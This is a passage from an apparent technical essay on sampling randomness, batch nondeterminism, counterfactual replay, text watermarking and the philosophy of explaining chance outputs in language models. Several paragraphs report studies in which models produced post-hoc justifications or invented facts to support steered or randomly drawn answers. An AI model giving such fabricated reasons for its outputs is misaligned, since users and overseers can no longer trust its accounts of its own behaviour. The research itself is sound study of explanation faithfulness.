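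An intervention by Chakrabarti gives better evidence that the choice of token mattered. Where a model and a stronger one disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti changed the sampling probabilities so that tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusual were picked less often. The change left the average disagreement the same. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent across six models. The method requires the stronger model's probabilities, so it doesn't show that the weaker model could have avoided the errors alone.

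A model's tendency to keep an earlier answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to keep it, but this tendency almost disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model. A "No" drawn by chance normally appears in the model's own turn, so the same bias would favor it. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a guessing game, the models' later answers followed a randomly sampled choice about 99 percent of the time.

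In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts and give a one-sentence reason. Their software read the probabilities of the two actions, adjusted them to a temperature of 0.7 and drew an action separately, rather than using the decision in the reply. In a condition where the copies could read each other's reasons, the drawn action contradicted the reason the model had just written in 27.2 percent of 92,874 decisions.

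The software discarded those reasons. In 11 percent of all decisions, roughly 10,000, it had the model write a new reason to fit the drawn action. In another 16.2 percent, it left the reason blank. Magistrali and Shani call the rewritten reasons "post hoc justifications", and the other copies of the model then read them as the deciding copy's reasons for acting. Contradictions were this common partly because many alerts were borderline and the draw was separate from the written reply. In an ordinary chat, the model writes its reason after the draw, so no contradictory first version appears and the reason can fit the chosen answer from the start.

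A model can also argue for a wrong answer that has a cause inside the network. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers found that they could often read a model's final answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards a wrong answer, the models changed their answers and sometimes invented facts to support them. This is closer to the case of P.S. and the shovel than a random draw is, because the experimenters put the cause there and knew what it was.

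### How much is left to the draw

Chance has very little effect on most tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that a single token often has a probability close to one, for example when it completes a word the model has already begun. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured this over more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced at temperature 1 while solving competition math problems. About half of the tokens came from distributions with an entropy below 0.01, which means the top candidate had more than 99.8 percent of the probability. Only 20 percent came from distributions with an entropy above 0.672, about the entropy of a 60 to 40 split between two tokens. The Yes/No example has an entropy of 0.50 at temperature 1.

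The tokens with high entropy tended to be words that turn or connect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest entropy. When Wang and colleagues gave the two groups different temperatures, lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it for the rest, while raising it for the rest could produce nonsense. They call the high-entropy tokens forks because different choices there can lead to different lines of reasoning.

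However, entropy alone overstates how many choices matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the probability is split between "company" and "company's", which mean nearly the same thing. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens helped plan the solution, and that most only varied the phrasing. At many positions, then, the draw decides the word but has little effect on the answer.

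A more direct test is to generate many continuations from just before and just after a token and compare their final outcomes. *Forking Fast* (2026) defines a forking point as a place where the distribution of these outcomes shifts by more than a set amount from one step to the next. The shifts can be so local that the researchers effectively missed the fork when they measured only every 32 to 64 tokens.

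Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, used this approach to find tokens that make a solution likely to fail. They had seven models solve mathematics problems and generated 64 continuations from each position they tested. They called a token a cliff token if the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell by at least 18 percentage points after it. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B was factorising 1,092, it wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations from there gave a wrong answer.

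They also recorded whether each token was the model's top choice. For five of the models, the table shows how often a token was not the top choice.

| Model | Lower-ranked tokens, as a share of all tokens | Lower-ranked tokens, as a share of cliff tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5% | 28.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.7% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6% | 62.2% |

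In a 500-token answer, Qwen3-8B would write about 15 tokens that the network had ranked below another candidate. Such tokens were 6 to 17 times as common among cliff tokens as among tokens in general, depending on the model. Chance also plays a part when the top candidate is chosen, since another could have been drawn. Counting those positions too, Ko and colleagues found that 22 to 36 percent of all tokens were chosen under real uncertainty.

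In the Qwen and Gemma models, however, most cliff tokens were the network's first choice, and many had a probability close to 1. Within both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger models had a smaller share of cliffs from lower-ranked tokens. As models get bigger, a larger share of cliffs seems to come from the network's ranking rather than the random draw, at least up to 8 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. Differences in temperature can't explain why the Llama models had the highest share of cliffs from lower-ranked tokens, because they ran at the lowest temperature.

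A second draw often helps when a solution has gone wrong. In failed solutions to school-level problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer on 60 percent of new attempts that started just before the first cliff token, compared with 23 percent of attempts that kept the token.

About a third of the solutions that contained a cliff token still ended in the right answer. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, two such tokens lowered the chance of success from 69 percent to 16 percent. The model then wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 80 percent.

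## Whether the draw counts as a cause: rerunning the model or replaying its random numbers

If a model answers "No" and its explanation attributes this to the question's wording, the explanation implies that different wording could have led to a different answer. Philosophers call such a claim about what would have happened under different conditions a counterfactual. Anyone can test it by rerunning the model with the other wording if the software always picks the highest-scoring token. But if the software draws tokens at random, the rerun also uses new random numbers, so a changed answer may be due to those numbers alone.

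Some researchers change the prompt but keep the random numbers from the original run, which treats the draw as one of the causes of the answer. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for running the model again instead, because chance is a basic part of the model. The two methods give very different results for a "No" that was drawn even though the network ranked another answer higher.

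### Keeping the original numbers

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the first method with a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Suppose the software changes "blue" to "purple". If it then generates the rest with new random numbers, the continuation might be a thank-you for asking and a question about the user's favourite colour. If it reuses the original random numbers, the answer continues that purple is the colour of lavender, keeping its original form.

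Chatzi and colleagues record the generator's state at every token and restore it at the same position in the second run, so that both runs use the same random numbers there. Restarting the generator from the same seed would not work, because the second run begins after the swapped word and would get the numbers used at the start of the first answer.

They also need a fixed rule for turning random numbers into a token, and they use the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random amount to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. To get each amount, the software takes a random number v between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise:

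g = −ln(−ln v)

Noise of this kind follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.

In the Yes/No example, "Yes" has a logit of 2.0, "No" has 0.6, and the temperature is 1. Suppose clearer wording would have raised "Yes" to 2.5 and left "No" unchanged. The table shows two possible runs that both ended in "No", and what happens to each when the software adds that run's original noise to the new logits.

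| | Noise for "Yes" | Noise for "No" | Original totals | Totals with clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | −0.19 | 1.82 | Yes 1.81, No 2.42 | Yes 2.31, No 2.42 |
| Second run | −0.19 | 1.50 | Yes 1.81, No 2.10 | Yes 2.31, No 2.10 |

In the first run, "No" won by enough to survive the change. In the second, the clearer wording would have produced "Yes".

Someone who has only the transcript can't tell which kind of run it was, but can work out the odds. "No" wins whenever its noise exceeds the noise for "Yes" by more than the gap between the logits. For two independent amounts of Gumbel noise, the difference exceeds a value d with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)). The calculation then has three steps:

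- With the original wording the gap is 1.4, so "No" wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.4)) = 0.198.
- With the clearer wording the gap is 1.9, so "No" wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.9)) = 0.130.
- Any noise that overcomes a gap of 1.9 also overcomes a gap of 1.4. Among the runs that ended in "No", the share that would still end in "No" is therefore 0.130/0.198 = 0.66.

A replay thus gives "No" again about two times in three. A rerun with new random numbers gives "No" with probability 0.13, whatever the first answer was.

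The two methods still give similar totals. In 1,000 runs with the original wording, about 198 end in "No". Replaying the same random numbers with the clearer wording leaves about 130 of those as "No" and turns none of the others into "No". Running the model 1,000 more times with the clearer wording and new random numbers would also give about 130. Counting answers can't show which method is right, because the methods differ only in what they imply would have happened in a particular run.

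### Working out the noise afterwards

Most software does not store the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, devised a way to infer it from the text, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. For the "No" above, the procedure first draws a total for the winning token from a Gumbel distribution shifted upwards by ln(exp(2.0) + exp(0.6)), which is 2.22. It then draws a total for "Yes" from a Gumbel distribution shifted upwards by 2.0 and cut off above the total for "No". Subtracting the logits from the two totals leaves one set of noise that would have produced "No". Repeating the procedure gives many such sets, and in about 66 percent of them "No" still wins when the noise is added to the new logits.

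This recovers the possible noise in the right proportions, but not the noise the software actually used. If an engineer had logged the random number, the result of a replay would be certain. In the earlier version of the example, the software used a running total with "Yes" listed first, and u was 0.85. The clearer wording moves the boundary between the answers from 0.802 to 0.870, so replaying that number always gives "Yes". The 0.66 reflects an outsider's uncertainty about a number the software has already used, whereas the 0.13 is the chance of an outcome the software has yet to draw.

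Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to find side effects of editing a model. They took models that other techniques had altered, for example to place the Louvre in Rome. For each one, they gave the unaltered model the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, which were unlikely to relate to the change, and had it write 500 continuations. They then replayed each sentence on the altered model with the inferred noise. If an edit had changed only the Louvre's location, the sentences should have come out the same. Even the most precise edits, which were to the older model GPT2-XL, changed them by an edit distance of 10 to 15 percent. Replay is better for detecting side effects than sampling with fresh random numbers, which would produce different sentences even if the edit had done nothing.

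### When a replay keeps the old token

The Gumbel-max trick has a property called counterfactual stability. A replay can switch from the original token to another only if the change multiplied the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues give an example in which token A, with probability 0.6, is drawn over token B, with probability 0.4. If the prompt changes and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the replay must produce A again, because A's probability rose and B's fell. In the Yes/No example, the clearer wording multiplies the probability of "Yes" by 1.08 and that of "No" by 0.66, so the replay may switch from "No" to "Yes". If the wording had instead raised the probability of "No" relative to "Yes", the replay would have had to produce "No" again.

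Stability keeps the two texts close token by token, but it ignores meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a model meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes option 2 more likely in the second scene too, although option 2 is now reckless rather than cautious. The paper proposes carrying over a description of the act, such as "cautious", and then finding actions in the new scene that fit it.

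Expecting caution in the second scene makes sense if the network favoured caution in the first. But if the draw decided between a cautious option and a bold one, the caution came from the random number, and we have no more reason to expect it in the second scene than to expect option 2.

Researchers often explain a system's output by looking for a small change to the input that would have produced a very different output. Beckers objects that a method favouring outputs close to the original makes such changes harder to find. He accepts that this stability is useful for some purposes, such as comparing two models, but regards it as a bias added to the counterfactual rather than part of its meaning.

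### Why the probabilities alone do not settle a replay

The figure of 0.66 also depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. A running total gives the same figure in the Yes/No example if "Yes" comes first for both prompts. Suppose instead the software put "No" first for the clearer wording only. The original "No" requires a u of at least 0.802, and the new one requires a u below 0.130. No number meets both conditions, so a replay would never give "No" again. The change in order would not affect the model's probabilities or how often fresh runs give "No".

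With more than two candidates, the order in which they are listed can make a large difference, even if it stays fixed. Beckers discusses an example with three outcomes, here called A, B and C. Under the original prompt, their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the draw produces B. The new prompt makes B impossible and gives A 0.4 and C 0.6. The first two rows below are his figures, and the others follow from the running-total method.

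| Method | Probability of A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Replay with Gumbel noise | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Replay with a running total, order A, B, C | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Replay with a running total, order B, A, C | 1 | 0 |
| Replay with a running total, order B, C, A | 0 | 1 |

Beckers objects that the Gumbel method favours C without any basis in the original result. But if the software picked B by adding Gumbel noise, the tilt towards C follows from how the software works. The objection is much stronger when researchers impose Gumbel noise on software that used a different method, because they are then replaying a run that never took place.

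Chatzi and colleagues avoid this problem when they generate the original text themselves with the Gumbel method. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise for a given text, so they need to justify the choice. They point to a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the highest total wins. They describe this as mostly an appeal to precedent. The choice is a reasonable convention for comparing texts, but it isn't evidence of what a company's software did when it gave a user a wrong answer.

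### Two readings of the same model

Beckers traces the disagreement to two interpretations of a language model. On the literal interpretation, it is a program running on a deterministic machine, and the seed fixes every random number. The idealized interpretation treats the model as a set of probabilities for drawing a token. The method of drawing is not part of the model, so a fair coin would do as well as any algorithm.

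Beckers illustrates the problem with the literal reading by imagining software that takes its seed from the clock. Someone runs a model on a Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have written if the prompt had been different. On the literal reading, the answer could change completely if the question also supposed that it was Wednesday. The day has nothing to do with the prompt or the reply, but it changes the seed and therefore the random numbers. Beckers concludes that people intend the idealized reading when they talk about a model. He notes that computer scientists usually treat programs that use randomness the same way.

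On the idealized reading, he proves that rerunning the model is the right method. In his theory, the actual outcome of a chance process shows only what the process produced under the actual conditions. It doesn't change the chances under any other conditions. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so any change to the prompt puts every draw under new conditions, and the original answer gives no information about the new one. The probability of "No" with the clearer wording is 0.13, and it would still be 0.13 if the original answer had been "Yes".

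Rerunning the model has an odd consequence when a change to the prompt leaves the network's probabilities the same. Beckers gives the example of two prompts that each lead to the same 1,000 equally likely outputs. If the first prompt produced output 1, the rerun method gives output 1 a one-in-1,000 chance under the second, whereas stability makes it certain. Many people share the intuition behind the replay. A gambler who declines to bet on heads and then sees heads come up will usually say that he would have won, which assumes that his bet would not have affected the toss. Under Beckers's theory, the toss would have been a new one in changed conditions, which is consistent, but the gambler may not find it convincing.

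Anyone can do a rerun, but a replay requires control over the sampling software, which companies don't give to users of their closed models. Beckers suggests using reruns to test what models say about themselves. A researcher could ask a model how it would have answered a different prompt and then run that prompt. He reports that Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tried such a test without random sampling in 2025 and found that the models did rather poorly.

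With random sampling, the test must also include reruns of the original prompt. Suppose the model's explanation for writing "No" is that the wording was unclear. Reruns with clearer wording give "Yes" 87 percent of the time, but reruns with the original wording give "Yes" 80 percent of the time, so the wording accounts for only seven percentage points. Replaying the same random numbers with the clearer wording would change only about a third of the "No" answers to "Yes". Comparing reruns of both prompts shows whether the wording matters in general, but finding out whether it mattered for this particular answer requires the random numbers that the software used.

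### A cause with no bearing on the word

On the literal interpretation, the draw is fully a cause of the token. With the logits, the list order and the seed, an engineer could show that the software had to write "No", and that it would have written "Yes" if u had been 0.75. But the clock reading that set the seed has no connection with the question or with the meaning of "No". The same clock reading would have picked an unrelated word in another conversation.

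Davidson required that a person's reason for an act both make sense of it and cause it. In P.S.'s case, the snow scene did both. The seed caused the model's answer but doesn't make sense of it. A story about unclear evidence might make sense of the answer even if it played no part in causing it. On the idealized reading, the account doesn't include even the seed, only the fact that "No" had a probability of 0.198 and was drawn. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether that would explain anything.

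### Explaining an improbable outcome

Carl Hempel held that an explanation of a chance event must show that the event was to be expected. On that view, nobody could explain a "No" that had a probability of 0.198, though they could explain a "Yes" from the same logits. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, answered with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black. He asked why, if the wheel is truly random, we should be able to explain a stop on red but not a stop on black, when the same mechanism produces both.

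Railton's example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle in a particular short interval. This is extremely improbable, because the average lifetime of such a nucleus is 6.5 billion years. Railton uses the physics of how a particle can escape the nucleus to derive a law that gives the probability of decay. He then notes that this was a uranium-238 nucleus, undisturbed by outside radiation, and concludes that it had a certain small chance of decaying in that interval. He adds in brackets that it did decay. Railton thinks this explains the decay completely, and that asking for a further reason why the small chance came true would be demanding "chances without chance".

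An explanation of the "No" can have the same form. The network computed logits of 2.0 and 0.6 from the question. The sampling rule turns those logits into a probability of 0.198 for "No". (And the draw produced "No".)

Railton would probably have rejected this for an ordinary computer. He wrote that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", and he applied this to gambling devices whose results depend on unknown starting conditions. A pseudo-random generator is such a device. If he is right, the probability of 0.198 usefully describes many runs, but the seed explains this one. Emery's *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation* (2012) argues against the view that real chances exist only where the fundamental laws leave the outcome open. Her position is more compatible with the idealized reading, on which "No" had a real chance of coming out even though the machine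 was deterministic.

### Why this word and not the other

A user who sees a false "No" usually wants to know why the model didn't say "Yes". Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, treats this as a different question from why it said "No". In his view, explaining an event means giving information about its causes. When the question is why the event happened rather than some alternative, the explanation must identify a cause that would not also have been a cause of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University had invited him. His liking for good philosophy, cool weather and trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to either of the other places.

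Lewis concludes that we can explain why a chance event happened, but not why it happened rather than the alternative, because everything that led up to the actual outcome would also have led up to the other one. He adds that this holds however probable the two outcomes were. On his account, nothing explains why a draw produced "Yes" rather than "No", even when "Yes" had a probability of 0.80.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon held a similar view. Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* describes Salmon's example of an urn in which 20 percent of the balls are green and the rest are red, almost the same odds as in the Yes/No case. Salmon held that if someone draws a green ball, the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red.

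Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. If we can explain chance events at all, he argues, we can also explain why they happened and their alternatives did not. As Sober sets out the proposal, a fact X is relevant to why E happened and not A if, supposing that one of the two happened, X changes the probability that it was E:

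P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

In the Yes/No example, the original wording gives "No" a probability of 0.198 and the clearer wording gives it 0.130. If the user was equally likely to choose either, the probability of "No" before we know the wording is 0.164. Learning that the user chose the original wording raises it to 0.198, so on Hitchcock's account the wording is relevant to why the model said "No" and not "Yes".

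Sober thinks this asks too little. He argues that an explanation must make what happened more probable than the alternative. A coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. By his rule, no fact about the wording explains why the model wrote "No" rather than "Yes", because "Yes" remained four times as probable. But under the same rule, the urn's contents can explain why a ball was green rather than purple, since there were no purple balls. Similarly, the form of the question explains why the model wrote "No" rather than "Perhaps".

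Hitchcock and Sober may be describing different things that users want. Someone deciding how to word the next question will find it useful to know that the unclear wording made "No" more likely. Someone asking whether the model judged the evidence to favour "No" needs to know that it didn't, and Sober's rule protects them from a misleading answer. Lipton makes a related point about a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may explain it by the government's failure to stock food.

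On the literal reading, even Lewis could accept an explanation of why the software wrote "No" rather than "Yes". The number u was 0.85, and the software writes "No" only when u is at least 0.802, so a number that high could not have been among the causes of a "Yes". Sober notes a drawback of such explanations. If someone draws 1,000 balls from the urn and gets 205 green ones, a deterministic account could explain every ball, but it might need 1,000 separate stories. Likewise, a log of random numbers would explain each answer in 1,000 runs, whereas the two logits explain why about 800 of them were "Yes".

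### What a true answer could contain

A user who asks about the "No" could therefore be told, truthfully, that the question made "Yes" and "No" the only serious candidates, and what in the text kept "No" plausible. The answer could also include that "No" had about one chance in five, that the draw produced it, and that clearer wording would have lowered the chance to about one in eight. If a log were available, the answer could include the random number and the list order too.

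An explanation could also include the fact that nothing in the network ranked "No" above "Yes". Lewis counts such negative statements as explanatory. In his example, someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and the reply that it was just coincidence rules out a plot. Telling a user that "No" was an accident of sampling likewise rules out a mistaken judgement and an intent to mislead.

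If Hitchcock is right, it is too strong to claim that any explanation of why a chance draw picked one word over another must invent a cause. A model can truthfully mention something that raised the chance of "No", even when asked why it didn't say "Yes". It invents a cause only if it says that factor decided between the two. For example, "The wording was unclear, which made a wrong answer more likely" could be true, but "I said no because the evidence pointed that way" would be false, because the network's scores favoured "Yes".

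Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues against Lewis that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason. That fits the "No" well. We can explain a lot about it, but the user may still feel that the question is unanswered, because on the idealized reading no further fact exists that would answer it.

Lewis also lists ways in which a true explanation can be unsatisfactory. One is that the explainer "may have said what he did not know" and had no good reason to believe. A model that attributed every odd word to the draw would be right about this "No", but it would give the same explanation for a "No" that the network had scored highest.

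## Draws settled by server load or a watermark key

A user who sends a model the same question twice at temperature zero can get two different answers, even though the software makes no random draw at that setting. This usually happens because the server was handling a different number of other people's requests each time. With a watermark, the software does make a draw, but it takes the numbers from a secret key so that whoever holds the key can later recognise the text. Both cases look like chance to the user, but someone with the right records could identify the cause.

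### Why the number of requests matters

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits while adding, but every logit depends on sums of thousands of products. Many models also store the results in a 16-bit format that is accurate to only two or three decimal digits.

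Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip (GPU) gives the same result every time, down to the last bit. A popular explanation, that the GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so the additions happen in an unpredictable order too, is therefore mostly wrong.

A server processes requests together in batches to make full use of the chip. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. With a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, hand the parts to different cores and then add up the partial results. Grouping the same numbers differently can change the total slightly.

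Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared a model's outputs for one request in batches of different sizes. Changing the batch size often altered the numbers in the output, but changing the content of the other requests in the batch never did.

These tiny differences change the text only when two candidates are almost tied. In an invented example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a recipe calls for "sugar, flour, and", and the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the numbers in a slightly different order reverses the two probabilities, so greedy decoding writes "butter".

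### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, and the answers split further after that.

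The researchers then replaced the GPU programs that do the sums (kernels) with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Suppose a user who received one of the eight "New York City" outputs asks why the model didn't write "Queens". Replying that the city is more familiar to most readers wouldn't explain the difference, however sensible it sounds, because that was equally true in the other 992 runs.

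Server load differs somewhat from a random draw because it acts through the network's own calculation. In those eight runs, the network scored the start of "New York City" above "Queens", so its internal state accounts for the word, which it doesn't do for a token picked by a random number. But that lead came from rounding, and the ranking might reverse if the server recomputed the state while more or less busy.

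### How often load changes an answer

Batching rarely changes any single token. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared batched and unbatched runs of five open models, counting only the tokens up to the first difference. Batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 percent of those tokens. In four of the models, where the runs differed, both tokens were always among the top three candidates.

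Small risks add up over a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.5 percent chance of changing, only about 8 percent of 500-token answers would stay the same. Khan and Kumar R (2026) found in *Vega-Fafnir* that running prompts in batches of four rather than one at a time changed 104 of 150 outputs from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, within 128 tokens. When they reran 60 of the prompts one at a time, none of the outputs changed.

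They also recorded the gap between the top two logits at each first difference. Across batching and two other changes to how the model ran, the gap was at most 0.375 in all 296 cases. In the Yes/No example, "Yes" leads by 1.4. Rounding on this scale would not overturn that lead, so a false "No" of that kind would have to come from a random draw.

One changed token can alter most of what follows. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes three prompts, chosen for their close margins, whose outputs differed in 91 to 119 of 128 tokens when the batch size changed from 1 to 32. With 32-bit numbers, which are rounded far less, none of the three diverged.

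Most of these changes affect the wording but not the conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two larger models 1,319 school-level maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama 3.1 70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. On those problems, the answer a student got could depend on how busy the server was. Accuracy hardly changed, because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

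Server load can also change the result of an ordinary random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports that batching disturbs logits by similar amounts everywhere, but that after the softmax the change is noticeable only for tokens whose probability is not close to 0 or 1. If rounding cut the logit lead of "Yes" over "No" from 1.4 to 1.3, the probability of "Yes" would fall from 0.802 to 0.786. A random number of 0.79 would then produce "No" instead of "Yes". The same cut would lower a probability of 0.999 by only about 0.0001. To replay a close draw exactly, an engineer therefore needs the batch size as well as the random number.

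### Background temperature

Users of a commercial model can't control the batch, but they can measure how much the model's answers vary. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposed expressing this variation as a temperature. A service's background temperature is the temperature at which an ideal system, free of rounding effects, would vary as much as the real service does when its temperature is set to zero.

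No such ideal system exists, so they used small models on their own machines as a reference. They sent 200 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano 100 times each at temperature zero, cut the answers off at 32 tokens, and worked out what share of the answers to each question were identical. They then ran a reference model at many temperatures to find the one whose spread of shares was closest to GPT-4.1 nano's. They used 30 of the questions for three other services.

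| Service | Matched to SmolLM3-3B | Matched to Llama 3.2 3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are pilot figures for models that newer ones have since replaced. The estimate for GPT-4.1 nano doubles when the reference model changes, so the second decimal place means little. The 32-token limit is a bigger problem, because the answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens and this test would have given that server a background temperature of zero as well. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 shows only that its short answers to 30 questions did not vary.

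The comparison with temperature captures how small the effect is. At a true temperature of 0.075, a token whose logit trails by 0.1 is chosen in about one draw in five, and one that trails by 1.4 in about one in 130 million. Like rounding, a temperature this low matters only in near ties. But two runs with the same batch size on the same equipment give the same answer, unlike random draws, which are independent of one another.

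### What batch-invariant computation removes

Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of load. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, produced identical text at all three levels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's developers built this mode on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

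The main objection has been speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version. In one case reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56 percent. The slowdown has since shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout that model's training and use, with minimal overhead. Xin and colleagues' system takes 4 to 17 percent longer per token than standard software, on average across the workloads they tested. Even so, *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services don't guarantee identical answers, and quotes a warning to that effect from Anthropic's documentation.

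The guarantee also holds only if the number of GPUs stays the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs changes the order of addition, even with batch-invariant kernels.

A fixed order makes the answer repeatable, but it doesn't make the winner of a near tie the better word. Khan and Kumar R showed this by making every pass through the model process five positions at once. Two ways of generating text, one of which guessed tokens ahead to save time, then agreed on all 100 prompts, but both differed from ordinary one-token-at-a-time generation on 66 of them. Processing five positions at once and processing one at a time are both repeatable, and neither is more correct, so an engineer's choice between them determines which of two nearly tied words the user sees.

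Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the default for a related reason. If a server always outputs "Queens", users can't see that another continuation was almost as likely. They would rather keep the probabilities stable from run to run and let individual answers vary.

### A draw that a secret key controls

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a reader won't notice but that someone with the key can detect. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described one of the best-known schemes in 2022. It uses the Gumbel-max trick, with numbers from a secret key in place of ordinary random ones. For each new token, the software does three things:

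- It takes the last few tokens of the text, for example the last four.
- It combines them with the secret key and each candidate i to compute a number r_i between 0 and 1. The same key and the same tokens always give the same number, but without the key the numbers look random.
- It picks the candidate with the highest value of r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the candidate's probability.

The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely candidates just enough that, over many different contexts, each candidate is chosen in proportion to its probability. In the Yes/No example, suppose the key assigns 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.85 to "No". The software compares 0.30^(1/0.802), which is 0.22, with 0.85^(1/0.198), which is 0.44, and writes "No".

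To check a text later, the key holder recomputes r for every token in it. Winning tokens tend to have high values, and less likely tokens need higher values to win. When "No" wins with a probability of 0.198, its r averages 0.83. When "Yes" wins, its r averages 0.55. In text written without the key, the average is 0.5.

The detector adds up ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens. Without a watermark, each token contributes 1 on average, so 500 tokens should score about 500, give or take 22. A score of 600 would come up by chance about once in 80,000 such texts. The detector doesn't need the model or the user's question. Tokens that were almost certain provide no evidence, because they are chosen whatever number they get. Short or predictable answers are therefore hard to identify, and rewording a text weakens the pattern.

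OpenAI built a text watermark but had not released it by August 2024. Google put a different scheme, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models, and Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2024. The software draws several candidates for the next word from the model's distribution and runs a knockout tournament among them, using scores computed from the key to decide each match. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Google has also published the code for other developers to use.

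### Causes that an outsider can recover

Someone who holds the key can explain the "No" without a log of random numbers. They can show from the text and the key that "No" received 0.85 and "Yes" only 0.30. If they also have the model's probabilities, they can prove that "No" had to be chosen and find other keys that would have produced "Yes".

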